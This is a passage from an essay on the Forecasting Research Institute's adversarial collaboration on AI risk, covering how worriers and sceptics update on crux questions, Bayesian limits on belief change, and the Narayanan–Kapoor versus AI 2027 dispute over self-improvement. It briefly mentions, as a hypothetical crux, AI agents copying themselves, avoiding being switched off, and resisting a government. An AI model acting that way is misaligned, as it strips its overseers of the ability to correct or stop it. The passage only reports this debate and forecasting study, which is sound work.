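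Even a positive answer would leave the worriers at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this question, one of their best, can be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical worrier and a typical sceptic. This is partly because a person's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later, so someone at 0.1 per cent can't consistently give herself more than a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1 per cent.

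The figures are also rough. The worriers' median was 40 per cent when they had about ten minutes to answer, and 25 per cent when they had about an hour to answer almost the same question. The groups might also disagree about what a positive answer meant. A worrier could see an AI resisting a government where a sceptic saw one that had met the evaluators' criteria only technically. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 doesn't settle the question, because breaking into a company doesn't show that agents can copy themselves and avoid being switched off.

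Both groups said they would learn a great deal if people they trusted changed their minds. The worriers' median estimate would fall to 6 per cent if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates, but the sceptics' would not move. Following those researchers is sensible if they would change their minds only because of new evidence, but less so if they influence one another, since a new opinion could then spread through the group without any.

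The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much people should trust a side's claims about 2100 if that side turns out to be right about 2030. Bayes' rule gives part of the answer. Being right on questions like the one about growth should add almost no trust, but being right on the one about dangerous abilities should add some, mainly among people who start out sceptical.

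Some opponents disagree even less about the near term. At a workshop in July 2025, Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* forecasters spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. According to the Asterisk essay, both sides thought AI might soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks but still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath is therefore little evidence for either side.

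The two sides do disagree about what happens when AI systems start to improve themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will begin within two to ten years and produce machines far more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles, such as the need to learn from the real world, to keep progress gradual. They have said they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve such self-improvement, so watching for it is a much better test than another benchmark score. The two sides still need to agree on how to recognise it, and in the Asterisk essay they said they were working together on ways to measure which future is arriving.
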